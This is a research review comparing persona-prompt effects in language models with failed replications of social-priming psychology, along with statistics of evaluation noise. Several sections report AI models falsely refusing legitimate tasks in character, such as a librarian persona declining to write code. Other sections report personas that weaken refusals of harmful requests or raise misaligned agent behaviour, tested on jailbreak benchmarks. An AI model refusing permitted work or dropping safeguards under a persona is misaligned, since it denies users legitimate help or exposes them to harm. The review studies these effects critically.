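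The prompts encouraged some of this. In one, the researchers told the model that its responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". But when they replaced the demographic group with "a human", accuracy did not differ significantly from the score with no persona. The instruction alone therefore did not cause the drop, and the assumption that a disabled person can't do maths came from the model.

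Gupta and colleagues also report bias in 80% of personas for this version of ChatGPT, 100% for the November 2023 version and 42% for GPT-4-Turbo. These percentages are less informative than they look, because a persona counts as biased if accuracy drops significantly on even one of 24 sets of questions, and some personas could meet that standard by chance.

Later tests had mixed results. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT-4o's predictions about drug safety. Some of the errors came from answers that cited the persona's identity, but accuracy still differed between personas after the researchers removed those answers. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), a test of hate-speech judgements, accuracy with the best demographic persona was within 1.5 points of accuracy with no persona. The worst persona could have reduced accuracy by more,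 and its result would be the closer comparison with the earlier study.

Newer models can still decline tasks in character. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) wrote a biography of a research librarian and used it as the system prompt for 12 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. The biography contained no instructions about programming. Claude Opus 4.8 included a disclaimer in 55 of its 60 answers, typically that it was a librarian and not a software developer, and in 12 of them it wrote no code. The average share of tests passed fell from 92% to 67%. GPT-5.5 gave no such disclaimers and never declined.

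Salomon and colleagues preregistered a test of whether persona effects differ between the two models, and found that they do. They noticed the refusals only while reading the answers, so that part of the result needs a fresh test. Both these refusals and those in the earlier case are false refusals from the user's point of view, but a librarian who can't program is a plausible character, while a disabled person who can't do maths is a stereotype.

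### False refusals in 16 open models

In September 2025, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested false refusal on a much larger scale. They combined their 15 demographic personas with nine paraphrases of the prompt, 16 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and three tasks. The three tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. These are all legitimate requests, so every refusal counts as false.

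With 15 personas and nine paraphrases, each text could appear in 135 versions. Running every version would have taken about 1.7 million prompts per model. The researchers instead drew ten combinations at random for each text, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling, for a total of 127,010 prompts per model. Random drawing gives every persona a similar mix of texts and paraphrases. Each persona still had about 3,000 offensiveness prompts per model, enough to estimate a refusal rate to within about two percentage points.

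False refusals averaged 1.4% on the logic task, 5.6% on politeness and 14.7% on offensiveness. On offensiveness, the rate ranged from 0% in Qwen2.5-32B to 87.36% in Llama2-13B. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less than older ones, and Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1% of the time. But Gemma's rate rose from 0.2% in Gemma-7B to 13.2% in the newer Gemma2-9B.

Refusal rates also varied with the persona. Averaged over models, they were 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 8.3% for a Muslim person, compared with 4.3% for a man. The researchers interpret this as a sign that vulnerable groups fare worse. But the high rate for a White person suggests that any mention of race may make some models refuse more often.

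The researchers compared the sources of refusal by measuring how much the refusal rate changes, on average, once one factor is known. The model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the paraphrase. They also ran a logistic regression, which estimates each factor's effect on the odds of refusal while holding the others constant. It estimated that switching from the logic task to the offensiveness task multiplied the odds by about 64, and switching the persona from an atheist to a Black person by about 14. The researchers conclude that persona effects "have been overestimated" and may be due to other factors.

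### Were persona effects overestimated?

The same study compared prompts with and without a persona on the offensiveness task, and the results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The table shows the five models for which the researchers highlighted a substantial increase.

| Model | False refusals without a persona | With a persona | Persona effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 75.0% | 87.4% | +12.4 |
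| Llama3-8B | 9.4% | 23.5% | +14.1 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0.0% | 17.3% | +17.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0% | 13.2% | +13.2 |
| Gemma2-27B | 0.0% | 3.8% | +3.8 |

Llama2-13B refused most of the time with or without a persona, so the persona explains little of its refusal rate. In Qwen1.5-32B and the two Gemma models, nearly all false refusals came with persona prompts.

The ranking of factors could not show this because it used only prompts that named a persona. It measures how much refusals depend on which persona a prompt names, while the table measures the effect of naming one at all. The ranking also treats each factor separately, so if personas cause many refusals in one model and none in another, much of that difference is counted as an effect of the model.

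Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues are right in a narrower sense. A team that tested only Qwen1.5-32B on offensiveness would have reported a serious problem with personas, while one that tested only Qwen2.5-32B would have found none. Neither result would justify a claim about language models in general.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to ordinary persona prompts, because these prompts did not assign the model a role. They asked, for example, whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive. A refusal to answer may be a refusal to speak for a whole group, which some users would consider sensible. A model told "You are a Muslim person" might behave differently.

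The method of counting refusals adds doubt. A program looked for answers that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", or with "no" followed by a comma or period. Several of the persona prompts read like yes-or-no questions, so an ordinary answer such as "No, a Christian person would not find this offensive" would count as a refusal. Prompts without a persona asked for a classification, so they would rarely cause this error.

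The refusals are concentrated where such answers are most likely. Gemma2-9B's refusal rate was 39.7% when the prompt left the form of the answer open, so prompts that demanded only a label must account for almost none of its refusals. Models may genuinely refuse more when the prompt leaves room to give reasons, but nobody can tell the two explanations apart without reading the answers.

Lists of phrases can also miss refusals. Using such a list, Liu and colleagues found refusals in 24.5% of one set of answers, compared with 29.5% using a trained classifier. When people checked 100 answers that only the classifier had flagged, 98 were refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some refusals, but they do not discuss answers wrongly counted as refusals, which could have inflated the persona effect.

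### The Safety Monitor persona

A persona can also increase refusals of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues, whose expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, gave Qwen2.5-7B a persona called "Safety Monitor" and tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training. Refusals rose from 42 of 79 prompts (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 33 percentage points for the increase. The increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the test had so few prompts.

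The persona's text contains safety instructions as well as a role, although its name suggests that the role caused the effect. Only the opening of the roughly 100-word text gives the model an identity, as a safety monitor and risk specialist. The rest tells the model to evaluate each request for risks and hidden intent, explain why a request is problematic, and keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". A developer could put these instructions in a system prompt without mentioning a role.

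The researchers also tried the bare sentence "You are a safety monitor", which raised refusals by 8.9 points, or seven prompts. At face value, the role accounts for half of the gain and the extra text for the other half, but with so few prompts, neither half is clearly different from zero. Even the bare sentence is partly an instruction, since a safety monitor's job is to prevent harm. A prompt with the same safety rules and no identity would show what the role adds, but the study did not include one.

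The next table gives refusal rates with each model's default system prompt and with the safety persona. HarmBench and PKU-SafeRLHF are larger collections of harmful requests.

| Model | HarmBench, default → persona | JailbreakBench, default → persona | PKU-SafeRLHF, default → persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% → 66.8% | 55.7% → 69.6% | 63.2% → 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% → 79.0% | 19.0% → 29.1% | 73.2% → 77.8% |
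| Mistral-7B | 94.5% → 96.0% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 93.6% → 97.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Llama's gain on HarmBench is better evidence than the JailbreakBench result because it is 12.5 points over 400 requests, or about four standard errors. Mistral did not improve on JailbreakBench.

Hu and colleagues think the zeros in the two R1 models occurred because the extra training on reasoning erased the earlier safety training. That may be true, but they also cut every answer off after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and models that reason at length may not have reached a refusal by then. Each model also generally judged its own answers, so a model that is bad at recognizing refusals would get a misleading score.

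The study did not measure false refusals. The persona prompt includes an instruction to avoid refusing harmless requests, but a model that had become more likely to refuse requests of any kind could show the same gains.

### When both kinds of refusal get worse

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. They assigned eight fictional characters to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones that resemble them. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona refused fewer of the harmful requests and more of the harmless ones than models without a persona. A single overall refusal rate could have hidden both changes, because one lowers it and the other raises it.

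Some of these false refusals have little to do with safety. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini without a persona answered that she lives in Mickey's Toontown. When it played a sarcastic teenager, it said it wouldn't hand out people's addresses, "especially not a famous mouse's". Answers to harmful requests can also be harmless. One character responded to a question about shooting a politician by talking about exposing the politician's failings. The scoring rules don't count this response as a refusal, although it gives no dangerous help.

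An LLM judge identified the refusals in this study, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 98% of 50 sampled answers, so the measure is more trustworthy than an unchecked list of phrases. The gaps were smaller in larger models but remained significant even in Gemini.

Refusal rates also changed during conversations of more than 100 rounds, which a single-question test would not detect. Refusals of harmful requests rose towards the level without a persona as the models gradually fell out of character. False refusals rose in conversations about the character's life and opinions but fell in conversations about ordinary tasks.

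Some personas weaken refusals of harmful requests, and *PersonaHate* (2026) independently reports this for three commercial models.

### Repeated effects and evidence on agents

Among the safety effects, the rise in toxicity under hostile personas has the closest independent replication. Liu and colleagues kept most of the original personas, request wordings and settings, but used different models and another language. Their results support the direction of the effect but give no reason to expect a sixfold increase in any particular model.

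The evidence for false refusals under demographic personas is weaker. Gupta and colleagues and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues both found them, but the two studies used different prompts and tasks and counted refusals differently, and several newer models in the second study showed almost none. The librarian result extends this evidence to a newer model and an occupational persona. The Safety Monitor gains come from one team's tests of small models and still need independent replication.

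Evidence on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps) is thinner still. *The Shadow Self* (2026) gave agents personas with no harmful intent. Misaligned behaviour occurred in 17.62% of cases with personas such as "risk-averse" or "public-first", and in 21.75% with opposites such as "risk-tolerant" or "self-first". The gap between risk-averse and risk-tolerant agents was 8.75 percentage points. These personas raise the same problem as the Safety Monitor, since "risk-averse" describes how to behave and is closer to an instruction than to an identity.

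*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses a tighter comparison. It adds a short biography to the start of 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, and varies only whether the biography includes the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Because the biography describes the user, the experiment tests how agents treat different people. The same one-sentence change could test the effect of a role assigned to the agent.

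## How the priming findings were tested and failed

### Elderly words and walking speed

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, ran the experiment on old age and walking twice, with 30 students at New York University each time. The students thought they were taking a language test, in which they had to make a four-word sentence from each of 30 sets of five scrambled words. In one version, many sets contained a word associated with old people, such as "Florida", "lonely" or "wrinkle". The other version used neutral words instead, such as "thirsty" and "clean". When a student left, a team member pretending to wait for a professor used a hidden stopwatch to time the student's walk along 9.75 metres of the corridor.

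Students given the elderly words took 8.28 seconds on average, and students given the neutral words took 7.30. In the repeat, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. Both times the difference was about one second, or 13%, and statistically significant, but the samples were too small to measure it precisely. The reported test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 seconds for the first run and 0.05 to 1.9 seconds for the repeat.

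To explain the result, Bargh and colleagues proposed that the words bring to mind the stereotype of an old person, which includes slowness. Thinking of slowness would then make slow movement more likely, because people use closely linked mental representations to recognize a behaviour and to perform it. The researchers kept words about slowness out of the test so that the idea could come only from the stereotype.

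The claim also required that students not notice the influence. The researchers gave the word task to another 19 students and questioned them right afterwards. Only one saw a connection with old age, and that student couldn't predict how it might affect behaviour. A further 33 students rated their mood after the task. Those given the elderly words were, if anything, slightly happier, so sadness did not explain the slower walking.

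The same paper reports that words about rudeness led students to interrupt a conversation sooner, and that photographs of Black faces, shown too briefly to notice, made students react with more hostility to a computer fault. No sample had more than 41 people.

### Infrared sensors in Brussels

*Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the walking test with 120 students in Brussels, replacing the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors. The words associated with old age were translated into French or adapted, using a survey of 80 people. Four experimenters who did not know the original study ran the sessions, and envelopes hid which word list each student had.

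Students given the elderly words took 6.27 seconds, and the others took 6.39. Judging from the reported spread of times, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower. The test is strong evidence against a slowing of one second, but it can't exclude a slowing of a few tenths of a second.

The team then examined whether experimenters' expectations could produce the original result. Ten new experimenters tested five students each. In an hour-long briefing, the team told half of them that the elderly words would make people walk more slowly, and the other half that the words would make people walk faster. The first participant each experimenter met secretly worked for the team and behaved as the experimenter had been told to expect. The experimenters knew which students had the elderly words and timed each walk with a stopwatch, while the sensors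 also timed it. The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Experimenters expected | Timing | Elderly words | Neutral words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 | 6.52 | +0.43 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 | +0.52 |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 | 6.01 | +0.06 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 | −0.63 |

In the sensor data, words associated with old age slowed students only when the experimenter expected slower walking. Experimenters who expected faster walking measured a speed-up of more than half a second with their stopwatches, while the sensors recorded practically no difference.

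The experimenters' expectations affected even students given neutral words. Across both sets of words, students took an average of 6.75 seconds with experimenters who expected slowness and 6.04 with experimenters who expected speed, a larger gap than the elderly words produced in either group. Doyen and colleagues suggest that experimenters changed their manner and that students picked up on it. They conclude that the prime and the expectation work together. This is plausible, but each group had only 25 students and five experimenters, and the researchers report no test of whether the effect of the elderly words, as timed by infrared sensors, differed between the groups.

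It is also uncertain whether expectations explain the New York result. Bargh and colleagues write that the experimenter who gave out the word task packed the tests in advance and picked packets at random. Doyen and colleagues incorrectly write that the original paper reports no precautions to keep this experimenter unaware of the condition. The precaution could still have failed, because the experimenter returned to the room before the student left, and Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the sheet was enough to identify the version.

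FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the walking study and classifies both as failures. One is the Brussels study, and the other is an earlier one by Pashler and colleagues (2011). Doyen and colleagues also mention an earlier study that did find slower walking, but they consider its timing as imprecise as the original's.

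### Professors, hooligans and cash

The professor effect seemed to have better support. *The relation between perception and behavior* reported it in four experiments, and longer priming produced larger effects, as one would expect if the effect were real. In the fourth experiment, people who had thought about professors or intelligence answered 2.6 more of the 20 questions correctly than people who had thought about hooligans or stupidity. The "13% better" in later accounts therefore means 13 percentage points.

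Other psychologists reported similar results. Shanks and colleagues collected them and found an average effect of 1.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores typically vary from person to person. With an effect that large, a typical person given the helpful prime would outscore about 85% of the comparison group.

Shanks and colleagues then ran nine experiments with 475 people and found no priming effect in any of them. In one experiment, they strengthened the prime by adding eight minutes of video, which showed either professors discussing cosmology or a documentary about hooligans. In a close repetition of the original with 50 people per group, people scored 40.5% after thinking about professors and 39.6% after thinking about hooligans. That experiment had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is similar in size to the published effects. In another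 experiment, the researchers told people how the prime should affect their scores, and the scores still did not move in the predicted direction.

To check whether the quiz was sensitive to effort, the researchers paid some people 20 pence for each correct answer. The paid group scored 44.5% and the unpaid group 38.6%, an effect of 0.63 standard deviations. If the published results were right, thinking about professors for five minutes would improve performance more than payment does, which is hard to believe. But the payment test had only 20 people per group, and in the same experiment the professor group beat the hooligan group by 4.3 points, which was not significant, so the case against the priming effect depends on all the experiments taken together.

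The researchers combined them by calculating a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The result was 12.1 in favour of no effect, so someone who had thought the effect ten times more likely to exist than not should now think it slightly more likely not to exist. The Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes the researchers assumed priming would have. If they had assumed very small effects, the evidence against priming would have been weaker, so the result counts mainly against the large effects in the literature. By then, journals had also retracted two reports on intelligence priming.

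### Forty laboratories, one procedure

Dijksterhuis offered to help develop a procedure that other laboratories could follow. He and his colleagues first repeated the experiment twice and found gaps of only 2.5 and 2.1 points. The gaps were 9.3 and 7.6 points among men, and there was practically no effect among women. O'Donnell and colleagues therefore required laboratories to test at least 25 men and 25 women in each condition. Every laboratory registered in advance when it would stop collecting data, and the organizers saw no results until all the laboratories had finished.

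Forty laboratories in 19 countries took part, and 23 met the requirement. The next table puts their results beside the earlier ones.

| Test | People | Gap between professor and hooligan groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *The relation between perception and behavior*, fourth experiment | Roughly 10 to 32 per group across the paper | 13.2 |
| First repeat by Dijksterhuis and his colleagues | 178 | 2.5 |
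| Second repeat by Dijksterhuis and his colleagues | 154 | 2.1 |
| Shanks and colleagues, third experiment | 44 | 1.4 |
| Shanks and colleagues, fourth experiment | 100 | 0.9 |
| O'Donnell and colleagues, 23 laboratories | 4,493 | 0.14 |
| O'Donnell and colleagues, all 40 laboratories | 6,454 | −0.02 |

The 95% interval for the 23 laboratories runs from −0.71 to 1.00 points, so its upper end is less than a tenth of the original gap. None of the 23 found a significant advantage for the professor group, and two found a significant disadvantage. The difference between men and women also disappeared, with gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 points.

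After the quiz, 62.7% of the students said there could be a link between the writing task and the questions. Among the rest, the professor group was ahead by 2.07 points, with an interval from 0.57 to 3.57. Defenders of the priming effect could argue that the prime works only on people who don't suspect it, as the theory of social priming would suggest.

This result calls for caution, because the researchers had not planned the analysis, and a similar one with all 40 laboratories gave an effect of 1.24 points with an interval that included zero. They also asked about the link only after the quiz, so the prime, or a student's impression of how the quiz had gone, may have influenced who reported a link. If so, the remaining professor and hooligan groups were no longer comparable. Even an effect of two points in about a third of students would still be very different from the original claim.

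The replication result somewhat surprised O'Donnell and colleagues because it differed sharply from an earlier analysis of the published p-values, which had suggested that the professor-priming literature contained real evidence.

### The wider record and its defenders

Studies of other primes, including reminders of money, also failed to replicate. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* concerns the claim that cues about achievement make people perform better, an effect that also appeared large in the original studies.

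Mac Giolla and colleagues (2022) surveyed 70 close replications of social priming experiments. Only 12 produced a significant effect in the original direction. All 12 came from the 18 replications that involved at least one original author, and none came from the 52 by independent teams.

Original authors may know how to run their experiments properly, or they may have more freedom and more reason to arrive at a positive result. The survey cannot separate these explanations. The professor report is a partial test, because Dijksterhuis advised on the procedure and vetted it, while many other people carried it out. Even with his guidance, the effect did not return.

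Bargh has replied to critics that priming effects depend on context and that replications often change something important. Ramscar and colleagues (2015) argued, for example, that the French words in the Brussels study were too rare to have much effect. The walking studies also differed in that the New York experimenter left the room during the word task and the Brussels experimenters stayed. The Brussels team also took care to direct students to the end of the corridor, which may have made them think about walking.

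Any of these differences could matter, but no preregistered study has yet confirmed that one of them explains the failures. The same kind of argument comes up when two persona studies disagree. Such an explanation becomes convincing when its supporters predict where the effect will appear and then find it there.

Defenders can also cite two large meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Weingarten and colleagues (2016) covered 133 studies of words that people encounter incidentally, and Dai and colleagues (2023) covered a larger and more varied set of primes. Both found an average effect on behaviour of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Both teams considered whether missing negative results could explain the effect and concluded that it remained.

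Critics doubt that statistical corrections can undo heavy selection in what gets published. If they are right, an average of published studies would mostly reflect that selection. Even an accurate average combines very different experiments, so it can't show that any particular one is reliable. The average effect, a third of a standard deviation, is also much smaller than the effects that made the professor experiments famous.

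### Effects that survived

None of this casts doubt on priming in general. Researchers have found semantic priming, such as the "doctor" and "nurse" effect, in many languages. These effects tend to be narrow and brief. Shanks and colleagues note that the benefit of having just read a word may not carry over to a different font, or from reading to hearing. But for the walking experiment to work, a word such as "bingo" had to bring to mind old age, then slowness, then slow movement, and the effect had to last until the student was out in the corridor.

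Priming can still affect behaviour when the prime and the choice are closer together. In experiments by Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and Loersch (2016), people playing a simulated card game were more likely to bet after seeing words such as "gamble" than after seeing other words. Each person saw both kinds of word over many rounds, so the researchers could compare each person's choices after the two kinds. In the walking and professor experiments, each person had only one prime, so differences in how fast people walk or how much trivia students know added noise to the comparison. Commentators on both sides of the priming debate have agreed that this difference in design had an important influence on which findings replicated.

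Persona studies usually have a better design than priming studies, because researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the persona. The model can start from exactly the same state each time, with no memory of the previous attempt, whereas a student who retakes a quiz remembers the questions.

However, rerunning a model doesn't produce a new population. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports a test that failed for this reason. The test asked models how many others shared their preference, but the "others" were repeated samples from the same model, which agreed with each other far more than people do.

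### An open instruction is not an incidental cue

The failure of elderly priming is weak evidence against persona effects, because a persona prompt explicitly asks the model to act in a certain way. Students who found words like "bingo" in a puzzle were not asked to act old. If they had been told to walk like an 80-year-old, they would surely have slowed down, and psychologists would not have been surprised. Some of the largest persona effects also follow direct instructions, such as the toxic answers ChatGPT gave when Deshpande and colleagues told it to be "a bad person".

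One experiment in Bose shows how an instruction can overwhelm a cue. Another agent either did the model a favour or did nothing, then made a burdensome request, to test whether the favour would make the model more willing to help. The model always agreed when its persona was described as warm and cooperative, and almost never agreed when it was described as skeptical and independent-minded. The favour made no difference with either persona. Bose therefore treats these personas as instructions and does not claim that the model has taken on a personality.

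A prime's effect also has to last until the person is tested, while a persona prompt normally stays in the model's input for the whole answer. Models can drift out of character in very long conversations, but most persona tests ask only one question.

Persona prompts are more comparable to primes when the outcome is accuracy, because neither supplies the answers. The professor-priming experiments show that a claimed gain from better use of existing knowledge can sound reasonable, gather years of published support and still fail to replicate. They can't rule out such a gain in models, which might respond to the word "expert" by writing out more steps.

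The measurement problems apply more directly to persona studies. In Brussels, stopwatch errors depended on what the experimenter expected and which words the student had seen, so they created a difference between the groups. The phrase list that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used to count refusals may have had a similar fault, since it was more likely to misclassify ordinary answers as refusals when the prompt included a persona.

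Bose found another such fault while testing whether a model would favour one group over another when dividing points. The software at first counted refusals as unreadable output because it didn't recognize their curly apostrophes. In the corrected count for one version of the test, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, and 2.5% and 1.9% of the time with the two personas. A persona therefore made false refusals rarer here, but more common in several of the models that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested.

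### When the model has read the textbook

Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of famous psychology experiments and their results. A model that behaves like the people in one of these experiments may be reproducing results from that text.

Bose tried to separate these possibilities with a classic conformity test by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the original, people secretly working for the experimenter all give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. In the version for models, five scripted agents write the wrong answer before the model replies. The prompt either names the Asch experiment or describes the exercise as a group task. The task is either the textbook one about lines or an invented one with strings of symbols.

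gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never followed the group on either task when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time on the textbook task and 39.2% on the invented one. In some of these answers, it gave the correct length but still chose the group's answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

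The name may have cued what the model had learned about how participants are supposed to behave, or it may just have acted as an instruction to conform. Naming the wrong experiment would help distinguish these two explanations, but Bose has not tried that yet.

The difference between the textbook task and the invented one was easier to see when a persona was added. With the cooperative persona and the name of the experiment, the larger Llama model conformed 46.2% of the time on the textbook task and 3.8% on the invented one. A researcher who ran only the textbook task would have reported a substantial persona effect, most of which would have disappeared with new materials. The invented task was also somewhat harder for the Llama models, so the two tasks are not perfectly matched.

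These experiments covered conformity and several biases in decision-making, but not social priming. A test of professor priming on a model would face the same difficulty, because the model's training data may include both the 1998 paper and the reports of failed replications. If the model scored higher after the professor prime, it could be imitating the published result.

In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) ran something closer to a priming experiment. A digital twin is a model with a long persona prompt based on a real person's traits and survey answers. Fan used Llama 3.1 8B to create twins of 100 people. In one condition, each twin wrote about a time it had felt grateful, and in the control condition it wrote about a morning routine. In another pair of conditions, the twins wrote a story about either having no control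 over a situation or being in control. They then rated their feelings on 7-point scales.

An earlier study did the same with 1,000 people and with twins based on GPT-4.1. The table shows how far the prime moved the average answer compared with the control story.

| Story and measure | People | Llama twins | GPT-4.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude: intended emotion | 0.81 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Gratitude: feeling uplifted | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
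| Gratitude: concern for others | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| No control: loss of felt control | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| No control: fatigue | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| No control: desire for predictability | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Both sets of twins showed larger changes than people in the emotions the stories were meant to produce. After writing about a lack of control, the GPT-4.1 twins reported a loss of control about three times as large as the one people reported. Effects on less closely related attitudes were small for everyone.

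This is priming only in a loose sense, because the request to recall an event and write about it is open, unlike a hidden cue in a word puzzle. The Llama twins also wrote the story and answered the questions in a single response, so the story was still in the model's input when it reported its feelings. A strong reaction may show only that the model kept its answers consistent with its own story, which is also what a model is asked to do in a persona prompt.

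Fan also had the Llama twins answer the questions without writing anything first. Their fatigue scores were practically the same as after the story about having no control, and clearly higher than after the story about being in control. Some of the fatigue questions refer to the writing task, so they make little sense without it. Even so, with the same model, personas and questions, whether the prime raised fatigue depended on which condition it was compared with.

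## Small effects, sampling error and picking the best persona

Two teams could test the same persona on the same model, with the same control prompt, and still report opposite results because they sampled different questions. Many persona effects on accuracy are only one or two percentage points, and many tests are too small to measure that. Researchers can make the problem worse by trying many personas and reporting only the best or the worst.

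### Counting the answers that change

A persona effect depends only on the questions where the persona prompt and the control prompt lead to different outcomes. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the persona, c the number that it gets right only with the control, and n the total. Questions with the same outcome under both prompts cancel out, so the persona effect is

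(b − c) / n

To find its standard error, give each question a score of +1 if the model got it right only with the persona, −1 if only with the control, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the persona effect. The average squared score is (b + c)/n, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which is (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

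√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This formula is practically the same as the general paired formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), applied to answers that are either right or wrong. The term (b − c)²/n is usually small, so the standard error is close to √(b + c)/n and grows with the number of answers that change in either direction.

Two published accuracy scores show the difference between gains and losses (b − c), but not their total (b + c). Suppose a persona raises accuracy by 2 points on 1,000 questions. If there are 20 gains and no losses, the standard error is about 0.4 points and the effect is very unlikely to be chance. If there are 120 gains and 100 losses, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the effect could easily be chance.

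If a study has 198 questions, as in one of Miller's examples, and outcomes differ on 10% of them, or about 20, the standard error is about 2.2 points. To reach significance, the persona would have to be correct on at least 15 of those 20 questions. With 2,410 questions, as in Zheng and colleagues' test, and outcomes differing on 5% of them, the standard error is about 0.5 points.

If the persona truly adds 1 point, about 29% of the 198-question studies would still find lower accuracy with it. Two independent studies of that size would find effects in opposite directions more than a third of the time, even if neither contained a mistake. With 2,410 questions and 5% disagreement, only about 1% of studies would get the direction wrong.

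### How many questions a small effect needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and 80% of results pass that threshold when the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

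Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (d − e²) / e²

where d is the share of questions on which outcomes differ, e is the true effect as a proportion, and 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. For an effect of 1 point and 10% disagreement, this is 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0001) / 0.0001, or about 7,800 questions. The table gives the number of questions for other cases.

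| True effect | Outcomes differ on 5% | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 62,800 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 4 points | 240 | 480 | 970 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Even the full MMLU test, with 14,042 questions, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 percentage points or more when the results for two prompts disagree on 10% of the questions.

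If a persona's true effect were 1 point, the 198-question study would get a significant result only about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if the persona had no effect. An estimate has to reach about 4.4 points in either direction to be significant, so every significant estimate would be at least four times the size of the true effect, and about one in nine would have the wrong sign.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in comparisons between language models. In its example, one model is truly 2 points better than another, and their outcomes differ on 10% of questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

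Card and colleagues also examined published improvements on GLUE, a collection of language tests, and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate statistical power. The estimate covers models from before 2020 and doesn't directly measure the power of persona studies. But an expert persona often changes accuracy less than a new model does, so persona studies need at least as many questions.

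A large, barely significant gain in a small persona study will probably be smaller when the study is repeated, even if the researchers reported everything they did.

### Repeated answers and temperature zero

A model can give different answers to the same question, because it normally picks each word partly at random. Researchers can reduce the resulting noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results.

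Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. Averaging K answers per question divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the study would still have only 198 questions. These figures are high because Miller's assumptions imply different outcomes on about 44% of questions, far more than the 10% assumed above.

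How much averaging helps depends on which kind of noise is larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares many pairs of models and finds that, in paired comparisons, noise from the answers is typically larger than noise from the questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Persona studies compare prompts on the same model, and the same questions are probably hard with both prompts, so averaging should help these studies at least as much.

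Ten answers to the same question are not independent, so an analyst who treats 1,980 answers to 198 questions as independent will get a standard error that is too small. The right procedure is to average the answers to each question first and then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. It is also a mistake to run the whole test ten times and use the spread of the scores as the only measure of error. Every run has the same questions, so the spread shows how much the answers vary but not how much the score depends on the choice of questions.

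Many researchers avoid random answers by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next word or piece of a word. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this in their tests of experts, names and colours. A zero temperature makes a result easier to reproduce, but the result still has sampling error because the questions are a sample.

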